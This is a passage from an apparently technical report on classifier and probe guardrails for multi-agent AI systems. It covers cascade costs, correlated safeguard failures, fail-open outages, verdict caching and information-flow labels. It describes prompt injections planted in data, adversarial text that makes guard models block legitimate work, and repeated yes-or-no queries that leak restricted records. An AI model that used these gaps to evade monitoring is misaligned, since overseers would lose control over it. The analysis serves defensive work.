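The probe can therefore decide clear cases in either direction. When it deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time, the pair had a lower weighted error than either alone, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That cascade seems to use a different setting, since deferring 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is again stronger than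 the evidence for better accuracy. The techniques also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

A cascade can't correct a mistake that its first stage makes with confidence. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that uses fixed text patterns, then a word-frequency classifier on an ordinary processor, and finally a small neural network on a GPU. They tested it on 3,196 attacks from sources not used in training. They report that the first two stages confidently labelled 2,307 attacks (72.2%) as harmless, so these never reached the GPU. But they also report that the GPU stage recovered 397 of the 2,307, so some must have reached it. The full cascade still missed 1,910 attacks (60%), while the neural network caught 97.5% when it was run on every prompt.

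### The expected cost, and thirty checks in a row

Every check in a two-stage cascade pays for the first stage, and only the escalated share pays for the second. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the share escalated is $p$, the expected cost per check is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's earlier cascade of two classifiers, the first stage used about a third as much compute per request as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the cascade's expected compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the large classifier would use on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute could therefore save most of the total, while escalating fewer requests would have saved little.

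The same formula applies to time. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 ms per prompt. A probe added only 4 ms when it used activations that the model was already computing. Suppose that a task needs 30 checks, one after another, that the guard model takes 70 ms, and that the probe escalates 5% of cases:

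$$\text{guard model on every check:}\quad 30 \times 70 = 2{,}100 \text{ ms}$$

$$\text{probe first:}\quad 30 \times (4 + 0.05 \times 70) = 225 \text{ ms}$$

The cascade reduces the added delay from 2.1 seconds to about 0.23 seconds. GuardReasoner takes 792 ms per check, which would make the delay almost 24 seconds.

This saving is worthwhile only if the probe escalates the right cases. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Llorente-Saguer's probe caught 80% of harmful ones, compared with 30% for ShieldGemma, 93% for Llama Guard 3 and nearly 100% for WildGuard. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also raise $p$. The main tests used models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and clean, single English prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the probe would perform on messages between agents.

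The escalation rate can also change during use. If new kinds of documents made the probe uncertain about half of all messages, the 30 checks would take 1.17 seconds, and the large model would receive ten times its usual load. If the probe escalated everything, the cascade would be slightly slower than the guard model alone.

A remote service adds network time to every call. At an assumed 30 ms per call, the guard model would delay the task by 3 seconds. The cascade would delay it by only 0.27 seconds, because the probe runs beside the agent's own model and only escalated checks cross the network. Pal and colleagues don't report how much delay the network added in their tests of hosted models, so a company would have to measure it on its own connection.

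A target for single calls also becomes less useful as a task makes more calls. If 10% of calls are slow and the delays are independent, 96% of tasks with 30 checks will have at least one slow call. Wrong blocks add up in the same way. At the 3.6% false-block rate from Uber's benchmark, about two-thirds of harmless tasks with 30 checks would be wrongly blocked at least once. At 1%, about a quarter would be. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% would interrupt only 1.5% of them, but that system enforces one narrow policy about weapons, not a detailed policy for each agent's job.

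### Agents on closed or different models

A probe reads a model's activations, but companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text. If the orchestrator in the staff database example ran on such a model, its owner couldn't attach a probe to it. The same is true of an opaque agent rented from a vendor. The model's developer can run its own probes, as Anthropic and Google do, but these are meant to detect violations of the developer's policy. They wouldn't detect that an email was going to a colleague the manager never named.

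Open models only partly solve the problem, because a probe usually works only with the model it was trained on. Llorente-Saguer trained a probe on the base version of a small Gemma-3 model and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. It caught 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while a probe trained on the instruction-following version caught 75.1%. Performance dropped much less when probes were moved between versions of three other models. A company that uses several models, or updates one, would still need to retest each probe and often retrain it.

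A company that uses both open and closed models could cover part of its system by placing probes on the agents that receive messages. If the notification agent runs on an open model, a probe can check the orchestrator's order before the agent acts on it, even if the orchestrator's model is closed. If both agents are closed, the company can run a small open model just to read their messages and attach a probe to that. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, a probe with its own separate model took 26 ms, which is longer than 4 ms but shorter than the guard models took.

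Neither arrangement lets a probe take a new policy for each agent. A guard model can follow a policy as soon as its owner rewrites it, but a probe has to learn the distinction from examples. Llorente-Saguer's probe needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, but the two sets differed in obvious ways. None of these experiments tested whether activations contain a clear signal for "outside this agent's job". For now, a probe is better suited to a few rules that apply to all agents, with a shared guard model handling the policies of individual agents.

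### The price of a million checks

Majhi and colleagues estimated what different classifiers cost to run at Amazon's cloud prices in December 2025:

| Classifier | Hardware | Time per check | US dollars per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (word frequencies) | Ordinary processor | 3.4 ms | 0.17 |
| LightGBM (decision trees on word frequencies) | Ordinary processor | 49.4 ms | 2.77 |
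| Mamba-130M (small neural network) | GPU | 24.3 ms | 6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (small language model) | GPU | 27.5 ms | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2B (larger language model) | GPU | 48.5 ms | 13.54 |

These figures are calculated as if each machine handled one request at a time, so batching could make the GPU models cheaper. However, Majhi and colleagues timed the checks on a 32-core server and a powerful A100 GPU but used the prices of much smaller machines. The same checks would probably take longer on those smaller machines, and therefore cost more.

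Their figure for the cascade, 3.58 dollars per million checks when 20.3% of prompts go to Mamba, is also slightly too low. It matches a calculation that leaves out the cost of LightGBM for escalated prompts, although LightGBM has already processed them. The formula $c_1 + p\,c_2$ includes that cost and gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = 4.15 dollars. This is still 39% cheaper than using Mamba for everything, but the cascade takes longer, at 43 ms per prompt compared with 24 ms, because LightGBM is the slower of the two models.

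Uber doesn't publish a price, but its load test allows a rough estimate. At 50 requests per second, one GPU would complete a million checks in about five and a half hours. At 3 dollars per GPU-hour, those checks would cost about 17 dollars, close to the estimate for Gemma-2B even though Uber's model is much larger.

At Gemma-2B's price, guarding a task with 30 checks would cost about 0.04 cents. A company running a million such tasks a month would pay about 400 dollars, plus the cost of spare capacity to cover busy periods and failures of the shared service. For a small guard model with short answers, the delay to each task and the number of wrong blocks are likely to matter more than the cost.

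## What fails when every agent depends on the same classifier

When all of a company's agents use the same classifier, its mistakes, delays and outages affect every agent. The classifier also receives messages from every part of the system, so the company has to protect it at least as carefully as any single agent.

### How false blocks add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks a share $f$ of legitimate events. If its errors are independent, all $n$ checks in a harmless task pass with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the task meets at least one wrong block with probability

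$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

| False-block rate per check | 9 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5.7% | 41.0% | 82.8% | 99.7% |

The 5.7% rate comes from *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which tested defences on legitimate retrieved text. Some of those errors led only to extra scrutiny, so the bottom row probably overstates how many tasks would stop. A company would need a false-block rate of about 0.17%, or one error in roughly 600 legitimate events, to interrupt no more than 5% of tasks that each involve 30 checks.

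Real errors cluster in certain kinds of task. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes in 95% of tasks but wrongly blocks 20% of events in the other 5%, perhaps because those tasks involve computer security. Its average false-block rate is still 1%, but only about 5% of tasks with 30 checks meet a wrong block, compared with 26% if the errors were spread evenly. The security team is much worse off, because nearly all of its tasks fail, and rewording a message and trying again rarely gets a task to the end.

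There is some evidence that false positives cluster around certain kinds of content. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorted a sample of harmless prompts that a detector had flagged. Technical instructions made up 30% of the sample, and discussions of security or software platforms another 26%. Orders from one agent to another often look like technical instructions, so a shared classifier might block them more often than ordinary chat.

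Training can also cause false alarms to cluster. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) explains that a probe may learn the position, length or formatting of the injected text in its training examples, then raise false alarms on harmless text with the same features. The paper proposes training the probe on harmless look-alikes and on clean runs of the same tasks.

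A wrong block may also change what an agent does next. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a guard called Policy-Guard lowered Claude Opus 4.8's average competence on harmless work from 88.6% to 74.1%. In 19 episodes with the guard, the agent also handed over the case before any attack had begun, compared with one episode without it. The benchmark excludes those episodes from its attack results, which makes the guard look more protective than it was.

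### Why a second check by the same classifier adds little

Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if the second is a copy of the first and reads the same text. For cases in between, let $p$ be the share that each one misses and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The pair then misses

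$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 10% and $\rho$ at 0.5, this is 5.5%.

In the staff database example, a planted instruction might pass unchanged from the database agent to the orchestrator and then to the notification agent. If the same classifier checks it three times under the same policy, all three results will probably be the same. If an agent paraphrases the instruction, the later checks run on different text, so they may catch an instruction that the first check missed or miss one that they would have caught in its original wording.

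The same model can give a partly independent second check if it answers a different question. MAS-Guard uses one Gemma model for both its local checks and its topic checks. In the AgentLeak tests by Kachuee and colleagues, leaks occurred in 23.1% of unguarded attack cases, 10.2% with local checks and 5.7% with topic checks. If the two checks failed independently, using both would reduce the leak rate to about 2.5%. The measured rate was 4.4%, which suggests that they miss some of the same leaks, although the margin of error is nearly two percentage points.

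### Measured overlap between safeguards

Majhi and colleagues compared the errors of two very different classifiers, one based on word frequencies and the other a small neural network. On familiar kinds of prompt, 23% of the errors overlapped. That is far more than chance would explain, although the paper concludes that the two classifiers fail on largely different inputs. Each classifier was wrong on only about 4% of prompts, so independent errors would have overlapped by about 2% to 4%, depending on how one calculates the overlap.

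*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model: a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes, two filters for unusual text, a prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that takes a vote over altered copies of the request. An automated attacker with information about each defence tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests in each of three runs. Without any safeguard, it succeeded 74% of the time.

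| Safeguards in use | Measured attack success | Prediction from separate tests | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |

The guard model provided almost all of the protection. None of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member alone, partly because most of the safeguards had stopped almost nothing by themselves. The guard model was also weaker against a second attack method, which succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. If all of a company's agents had relied on that guard model, they would all have been exposed to the higher rate at the same time.

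Two safeguards can miss the same attacks without having the same flaw. When the attacker ran twice against the unprotected model, it tended to succeed on the same requests both times, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Much of the overlap between safeguards' misses therefore came from requests that were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place.

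Overlap between safeguards' errors can reduce the total number of false blocks, because two safeguards that reject the same harmless request block only one request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. If the errors had been independent, the expected number would have been 81. But when all seven ran together, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, and these changes interacted. A company that measures each safeguard separately could therefore badly underestimate how many harmless requests the combination will refuse.

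Neither study compared two guard models with each other. Guard models from different developers may have been trained on similar conversations, so their errors could overlap more than those of the dissimilar pair that Majhi and colleagues studied.

### Classifiers trained on chat, used on agents

Most guard models learned from prompts typed by people and replies written by chatbots. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested several of them on ATBench, a set of long records of agents' actions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

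| Guard model | Agent records |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 7.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 8.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 9.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B, trained on agent records | 71.1 |
| UniGuard-0.6B, trained on several formats | 66.4 |

The small Qwen3Guard model scored between 66 and 86 on eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses. But all three chat-trained models did so badly on agent records that combining two of them would probably have added little protection.

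The format seems to explain much of the drop. Pham and colleagues rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, as an agent's record and as an exchange between several agents, then trained the small Qwen3Guard model on all the versions. Its score on agent records rose by 57 points, while its average score on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. However, a language model wrote the new training records, and ATBench doesn't test single messages between agents.

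Confidence scores also became unreliable. On agent records, the original small model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points, compared with 8 after the new training. A cascade depends on these scores to decide which cases to escalate.

Kachuee and colleagues' results come closer to messages between agents, because in ACIArena a compromised agent tries to mislead the others. These are the attack success rates with GPT-5.6-Terra as the acting model:

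| Guardrail | One agent (ASB) | Several agents (ACIArena) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 24.0% |
| LlamaFirewall | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| AgentDoG | 9.9% | 23.4% |
| ToolSafe | 4.3% | 22.2% |
| MAS-Guard | 13.2% | 11.0% |

LlamaFirewall, AgentDoG and ToolSafe prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against a single agent, but had almost no effect on attacks that passed between agents. AgentDoG and ToolSafe were trained on agents' actions, so such training doesn't guarantee protection for a group of agents. The single-agent and multi-agent benchmarks also use different kinds of attack, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the messages between agents. AgentDoG and ToolSafe also disrupted too much harmless work on the ASB benchmark to meet the study's utility criterion.

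Tests on single agents found similar weaknesses. The guard models in *ToolSafe* (2026) usually recognised unsafe tool calls when the user had made a harmful request, but were much worse at recognising those caused by prompt injection. Many also flagged harmless calls because the agent's history contained an injection. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that, for three of four acting models, the safety of a model's text was a poor predictor of the safety of its tool calls.

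*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two prompt injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on two versions of a professional email that differed in one clause, so that only one version claimed authority. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The emails contained none of the stock phrases that these classifiers learned to detect, much like the messages from compromised agents in ACIArena.

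*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found four detectors that transferred fairly well to two agent benchmarks, each catching more than half of the injections with almost no false alarms. Even these missed most injections unrelated to the agent's task. False alarm rates on ordinary prose didn't predict those on tool outputs, so the paper recommends that developers measure errors on their own agents' tool outputs and estimate how many tasks those errors would block.

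### When the classifier doesn't answer

A shared service can crash or lose its network connection. The calling software must then either fail open, which lets the event through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it.

Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* describes guardrails that can fail closed or open, depending on the customer's settings. The guardrails send text to Llama Guard 3-8B, and customers can set each category of harm to "block" or "flag". If the guard model doesn't respond and the customer has set at least one category to "block", the request stops. If the customer has used only "flag", the request continues without evaluation. A customer who chose only "flag" to reduce wrong blocks therefore runs without a check during an outage. MAS-Guard also fails open when its deadline expires.

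An outage of a shared classifier affects every agent at once. A service that is unavailable for 0.1% of a month is down for about 43 minutes. During that time, a system that fails closed stops completely, while one that fails open lets attackers act without interference from the classifier. Separate classifiers would also fail, but probably at different times.

Developers often choose by accident whether a guardrail fails open or closed. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, attributes the result to how a programmer happened to handle errors. Code that logs a timeout and continues fails open, while code that turns any error into a refusal fails closed. The post recommends deciding separately for each use, based on the harm a missed attack or a false outage would do, and recording every bypass.

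In the staff database example, the owner could let the database agent keep reading the public table during an outage but hold all outgoing emails. A planted instruction might then enter the system unchecked at step 4, so the hold at steps 6 and 7 would have to be strict. A fixed rule could release emails to addresses the manager had typed, provided another rule checked the content for private data. tianpan.co also suggests a smaller local classifier as a fallback. This lets work continue, but an attacker who can overload the main service can force the system to use the weaker check.

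### Slow answers and overload

A slow answer can have the same effect as an outage if it arrives after the deadline. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the time for one guarded model call as

$$L = T_{\text{input check}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{output check}} + 2\,T_{\text{network}}.$$

The delays add up because the model waits for the first check and the user waits for the second. Khatri and colleagues cite delays of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for different guard models. Cloudflare reports that its guardrails typically add about 500 ms per request, so 30 checks in a row would add about 15 seconds. Llama Guard 3-8B took only 29 ms per input in the batch test described earlier, so a hosted service can add considerably to the model's own time.

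Late answers add up over a task, as false blocks do. Running several checks on one event in parallel helps, because the agent waits only for the slowest. Checks on successive steps can't run in parallel when each step depends on the one before.

Delays grow sharply as a service approaches its capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a service that can handle $\mu$ requests per second and receives $\lambda$ takes an average of

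$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda} \text{ seconds}$$

per request. With a capacity of 100 requests per second, the average is 20 ms at 50 requests, 100 ms at 90 and a full second at 99. Batching changes the exact numbers, but a busy service still slows down in this way.

Agents can easily create peaks in demand for a shared classifier. If an orchestrator starts 50 workers at once, the classifier receives 50 streams of checks, and agents that retry after a timeout add requests when it can least handle them. Limiting each agent's requests would stop one agent from delaying the others. The service could also check irreversible actions, such as payments, before routine messages.

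### Attacks that cause false blocks

An attacker may want the classifier to block legitimate work. Research reported by tianpan.co found that short pieces of adversarial text made Llama Guard 3 wrongly reject more than 97% of the requests that contained them. The attacker only needs a way to get the text into other people's requests.

If an attacker planted text designed to trigger the classifier in the public staff table, the classifier might reject every result that the database agent retrieved. Agents that copied the text into their messages would spread the problem to steps the attacker never touched. The attacker might not even need specially designed text, because *ToolSafe* found that an ordinary injection in an agent's history led many guard models to flag harmless calls.

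A company can limit the damage by removing only the flagged item and letting the rest of the task continue. It can also record where each blocked text came from, so that staff can trace a sudden rise in blocks to one table row instead of investigating dozens of failing agents. It shouldn't switch the classifier off automatically when blocks increase, because an attacker could then cause false blocks to disable it.

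### Reusing a stored verdict

A service could save work by storing each verdict and returning it when the same request arrives again. With prefix caching, by contrast, the classifier reuses part of the computation but still makes a new decision. A stored verdict is correct only if everything that determined the first decision is still the same.

Suppose the payroll agent asks for permission to "send this salary table" to the company's accountant, and the service allows it. If the service stores the verdict under the text alone, the marketing agent could later send the same table to an advertising agency. The service therefore needs a longer cache key, which is the set of values that must all match before it can reuse a verdict:

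| Part of the key | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact content, including attachments | A changed salary table passes under the old approval |
| Sender | The marketing agent uses the payroll agent's approval |
| Receiver | The table goes to an agency instead of the accountant |
| Principal | An intern's request passes because a manager's did |
| Action | Approval to read the table becomes approval to email it |
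| Policy version | An old approval survives a new restriction |

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* illustrates why the principal matters. The correct rate for an agent to send its email was 0% when the user's delegation was restrictive and about 100% when it was permissive. A principal's name may not be enough, because the same manager can authorise an email in one task and forbid it in another, so the key should also identify the task's authorisation.

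Cloudflare says it may change its underlying guard model, so the cache key should also include the classifier version. The service shouldn't cache verdicts that depend on running totals. In the refund example, a 500-dollar payment may be acceptable in the morning but break the daily limit an hour later, even though the key is the same.

Reusing stored verdicts for similar texts, not just identical ones, would produce more matches. But two nearly identical emails can have different recipients, and a verdict on one may be wrong for the other. Stored verdicts also preserve mistakes until they expire. A missed attack will pass every time it returns with the same key, and a false block will keep stopping the same work. One fallback suggested on tianpan.co is to use stored verdicts during outages, when no new check can correct them.

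### The service that reads everything

To check all nine steps of the staff database example, the classifier needs the manager's request, the rows from the database, the summary and the outgoing email. None of the three agents receives all of this, so an attacker who broke into the classifier's logs could learn more than by taking over any single agent. The classifier also reads untrusted text and may follow instructions hidden there. Its owner should give it no tools, so that the worst direct result is a wrong verdict.

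One way to limit how far a breach can spread is to isolate tenants, the separate customers or departments that use the service. Each tenant gets its own logs, stored verdicts and encryption keys. The service should also store each tenant's prompt text separately, because an unusually fast answer could reveal that another tenant had recently sent the same text. Isolation reduces the savings from sharing, and the classifier still reads each tenant's messages in full.

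Redaction removes sensitive details before a message leaves the agent's environment. A local program could replace a social security number with a label such as "social security number 1" and reuse that label each time the number appears. The classifier could still tell that an email contains private data and compare its recipient with the manager's request. But pattern-based redaction would miss paraphrases like those in AgentLeak, and heavy redaction can remove facts the classifier needs.

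Local first-stage checks keep most messages away from the central service. In Majhi and colleagues' cascade, only 1.9% of familiar prompts reached the final neural network. But the full cascade had an F1 score of 91.1, lower than its word-frequency classifier alone (96.8) or its neural network alone (96.0). The fixed text patterns at the start misclassified some prompts before they reached either classifier. The escalated messages may also be the most sensitive, so a small share of the traffic could still contain much of the private data.

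A probe on the agent's own model needs no outside service. Khatri and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1-8B that ran in under a millisecond and had an F1 score of 83.5 on the Aegis 2.0 safety benchmark, slightly above the 81.9 reported for the guard model WildGuard. They tested it on only one acting model and not on messages between agents. Such a probe also can't supply facts held by another department, though a yes-or-no query to that department could provide one without sending the whole record to a central classifier.

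## Carrying data restrictions from one agent to the next

Data can carry a taint label, a mark that records its origin and the restrictions on its use. A guardrail can then read a restriction from the label instead of looking it up in another department's records. Security engineers call tracking and enforcing these labels information-flow control. In the Project Titan case, the research department's log entry would reach the marketing agent with a label that forbids sending anything derived from the entry outside the company.

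Wu and Gong illustrate how a restriction can get lost with a log entry that agents rewrite twice:

1. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. "Improved login security"

A label based on origin applies to all three versions because each derives from the research department's log, however it is worded. A filter that searches for "Titan" would catch only the first.

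However, the third version is probably harmless, because it does not contain the name Titan or reveal anything about the project to a customer. The label still blocks the sentence, so a company that uses labels also needs a safe way to remove them from harmless text.

### How labels combine and spread

If an agent writes something based on two inputs, $x$ and $y$, the result gets the restrictions of both:

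$$R(\text{output}) = R(x) \cup R(y)$$

Software applies the restrictions on all of a language model's inputs to its output because it usually can't tell which parts of the input the model relied on. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) track secrecy and trustworthiness separately. Their secrecy labels can list a document's permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. Data that combines trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted.

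These rules never remove a restriction, so labels gradually spread to harmless data, a problem called label creep. It is worst for agents with memory. Once the marketing agent has read the Titan log, the software has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly influenced by the log, including an invitation to the summer party. Costa and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to find the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone.

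In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through different arrangements of agents, without using language models. Each main task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Any agent that received such data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They measured the share of tool calls that ended up labeled sensitive.

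With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending every message through an orchestrator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with directly linking only the agents that needed to communicate. The orchestrator picked up labels from some agents and passed them to others. Linking every pair of agents avoided the problem, but the number of links to monitor would rise from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped.

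No arrangement stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need ways to remove labels from data. Their measure may overstate the harm, because it counts every labelled call as a loss even though a real policy might allow many of them.

### How Distributed Sentinel stops the Titan email

In Wu and Gong's Distributed Sentinel, every agent has a sidecar, a small program that intercepts everything the agent sends and receives. Each sidecar can read only its own department's records and rules. The Titan case would go as follows:

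1. The research agent writes its log entry. Its sidecar matches the text to the project's record and attaches a signed token. The token contains an identifier for the record, the label "NDA", a rule against external audiences, and a digital signature that reveals any tampering.
2. The marketing agent receives the entry and drafts an email to customers. Its sidecar keeps the token.
3. When the agent tries to send the email, the sidecar holds it and simulates the action. It copies the marketing department's records, applies the email's effects to the copy, and checks the department's own rules. The email passes because marketing has no rule about Titan.
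4. The sidecar then asks the research department's sidecar whether information from this record may go to an external audience. The answer is no.
5. The marketing sidecar blocks the email and logs the violation. The marketing agent doesn't learn why Titan is restricted.

If the company had already announced Titan and updated its record, the answer at step 4 would be yes and the same email could go out.

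Step 1 is a weak point because a language model has to recognise what the text refers to. Wu and Gong tested this on 20 short examples with GPT-5 mini. It identified both the data and its destination correctly in all five examples with exact names, but in only five of the eight paraphrased ones. It confused "comp data", which meant pay bands, with salary data. Once a sidecar has attached a label, the label can persist however often the text is paraphrased, but a paraphrase can still cause the sidecar to attach the wrong label. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, treat perfect tracking of where each input came from as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

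### How many legitimate actions it blocks

Wu and Gong tested the system on their 200 workflows and compared it with GPT-5.4 judging single actions and with a program that searches for sensitive keywords:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

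Removing the tokens lowers the F1 score the most, to 0.53, while removing the queries between departments lowers it to 0.62. The system adds about 106 ms to each action, including 90 ms to match text to records. A task with 30 actions in a row would take about 3.2 seconds longer.

The paper doesn't report how many legitimate workflows the system blocked, but simple arithmetic on the published scores gives the answer. The recall figures for each category add up to 154 of the 160 violations. Only one whole number of wrong blocks then fits both of the other scores:

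$$\text{precision} = \frac{154}{154 + 11} \approx 0.93, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{154 + 29}{200} \approx 0.92$$

The system therefore blocked 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows, or 27.5%, while the GPT-5.4 judge and the keyword rules blocked none.

The F1 score hides this problem because violations make up 80% of the test. A guardrail that blocked everything would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, which gives

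$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 1}{0.80 + 1} \approx 0.89.$$

This useless guardrail would beat both of the alternatives in the table.

Violations are probably much rarer in a real company. Suppose they make up 1% of actions and the system's error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 actions, the system would correctly block about 96 of the 100 violations but wrongly block about 2,720 of the 9,900 legitimate actions. Its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, would be 3.4%. This calculation and the two before it are not from the paper.

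The real rate of wrong blocks may be lower, since Wu and Gong designed the legitimate workflows to resemble violations. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only forty cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 43%. The 24 professionals in their user study guessed that the system would block less than 2% of legitimate operations. Even at a 2% rate, about two-thirds of its blocks would be wrong if violations made up 1% of actions.

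The system did worse in another of Wu and Gong's experiments, in which GPT-5.4-nano was the acting agent and a small fine-tuned model matched the text it wrote to records. The reported precision of 0.883 and recall of 0.944 imply that the system wrongly blocked about 20 of the 40 legitimate workflows. The recall also conflicts with Wu and Gong's reason for favouring the small model, which is that it reportedly let through only 2.9% of violations, the fewest of five models tested. A recall of 0.944 means that it missed 5.6%, which would be the most.

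Distributed Sentinel also gave less protection when the model was already cautious. It stopped about 95% of the violations that GPT-5.4-mini went ahead with, but only 59% of the far fewer that Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead with. Claude had refused most of the risky requests itself, and the ones it missed were apparently also harder for the guardrail to catch.

A company that can put all its rules in one place may not need this design. Wu and Gong's rule-based program, which had every department's rules, classified 197 of the 200 workflows correctly, compared with 183 for Distributed Sentinel. The main reason to distribute the checks is to keep each department's records private.

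### Violations that no single department can recognise

Wu and Gong present a theorem that their distributed checks detect every violation that a central check with all the records would detect. The theorem assumes that each relevant constraint appears in at least one department's records and that the tokens reach the sidecar that has to decide. Titan meets the first condition because the research department has both the project's record and the rule against disclosing it.

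The theorem fails when a violation arises only from combining facts from different departments. Suppose human resources lets agents publish the average salary at each office, and facilities lets them publish the number of employees there. A marketing agent puts both on the company's careers page. The Lyon office has only one employee, so the page reveals her exact salary.

Neither department's sidecar would block the page, because human resources has no headcounts and facilities has no salaries. Even if human resources has a rule against publishing anyone's salary, its sidecar can't determine that the Lyon average describes one person. A central check with both the average and the headcount could block the page.

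The theorem does not cover this case because its proof assumes that a department with the right rule also has all the facts needed to apply it. The theorem therefore covers only violations that one department could recognise from its own records.

Distributed Sentinel nevertheless caught 19 of the benchmark's 20 cases in which harmless fields combine to identify someone. Judging by a code excerpt in the paper, it collects the types of data from every step of a workflow and blocks certain combinations, such as salaries with personal details, if the last step sends them outside the company. This works when someone has listed the dangerous combination in advance and one check receives all the data types. Wu and Gong leave the general problem to future work.

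The theorem also assumes that learning more facts never turns a block into permission, so it doesn't cover ordinary exceptions. For example, if the legal department records that the Titan agreement has expired but the research department doesn't update its record, a central check could allow the email while Distributed Sentinel would still block it.

### What the yes-or-no answers reveal

Wu and Gong claim that each query between departments reveals at most one bit, since the answer is only yes or no. This is true of a single query, but $k$ queries can reveal up to $k$ bits. The research department in their imaginary company has 234 records. A compromised marketing sidecar could ask about each one and learn which are restricted. At 6.3 ms per query, this would take about 1.5 seconds.

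The token can reveal more than the answers do. In the Titan example, it contains the project's name and the label "NDA", so the marketing sidecar has the name and the reason for the restriction before it sends any query. Random identifiers would fix part of this problem.

Wu and Gong also describe two cryptographic options. With a zero-knowledge proof, the research department can prove that its answer is correct without disclosing the records behind it. But the other department still receives the answer, so repeated queries reveal as much as they would without the proof. With encrypted counting, a department learns how many records in a group are restricted but not which ones. It could still find out whether a particular record is restricted by asking about a group of ten, then about the other nine, and subtracting the second count from the first.

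An agent can also learn from the blocks themselves. For example, a hijacked marketing agent could try to send log entries to an outside address one at a time and note which ones the sidecar stopped.

Wu and Gong acknowledge the danger of repeated queries and suggest limiting their number or adding random noise to the answers. Noise would hide some information, but a resulting false answer could block a legitimate email or release a secret one. A department could instead answer only queries that include a valid token for the record, and alert its staff when another department asks about unusually many records.

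### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planner

Labels can also protect agents from prompt injection. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planner, the model that chooses the next action. In the staff database example, FIDES could handle the manager's request this way:

1. The database returns its rows. The software labels the free-text fields as untrusted because outsiders can write in them.
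2. FIDES stores these fields in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names. The planner never reads the planted instruction.
3. To get a summary, the planner sends the variable names to a second model that has no tools. The software stores the summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner calls the email tool with the address from the manager's request and the name of the summary variable. The software fills in the text.
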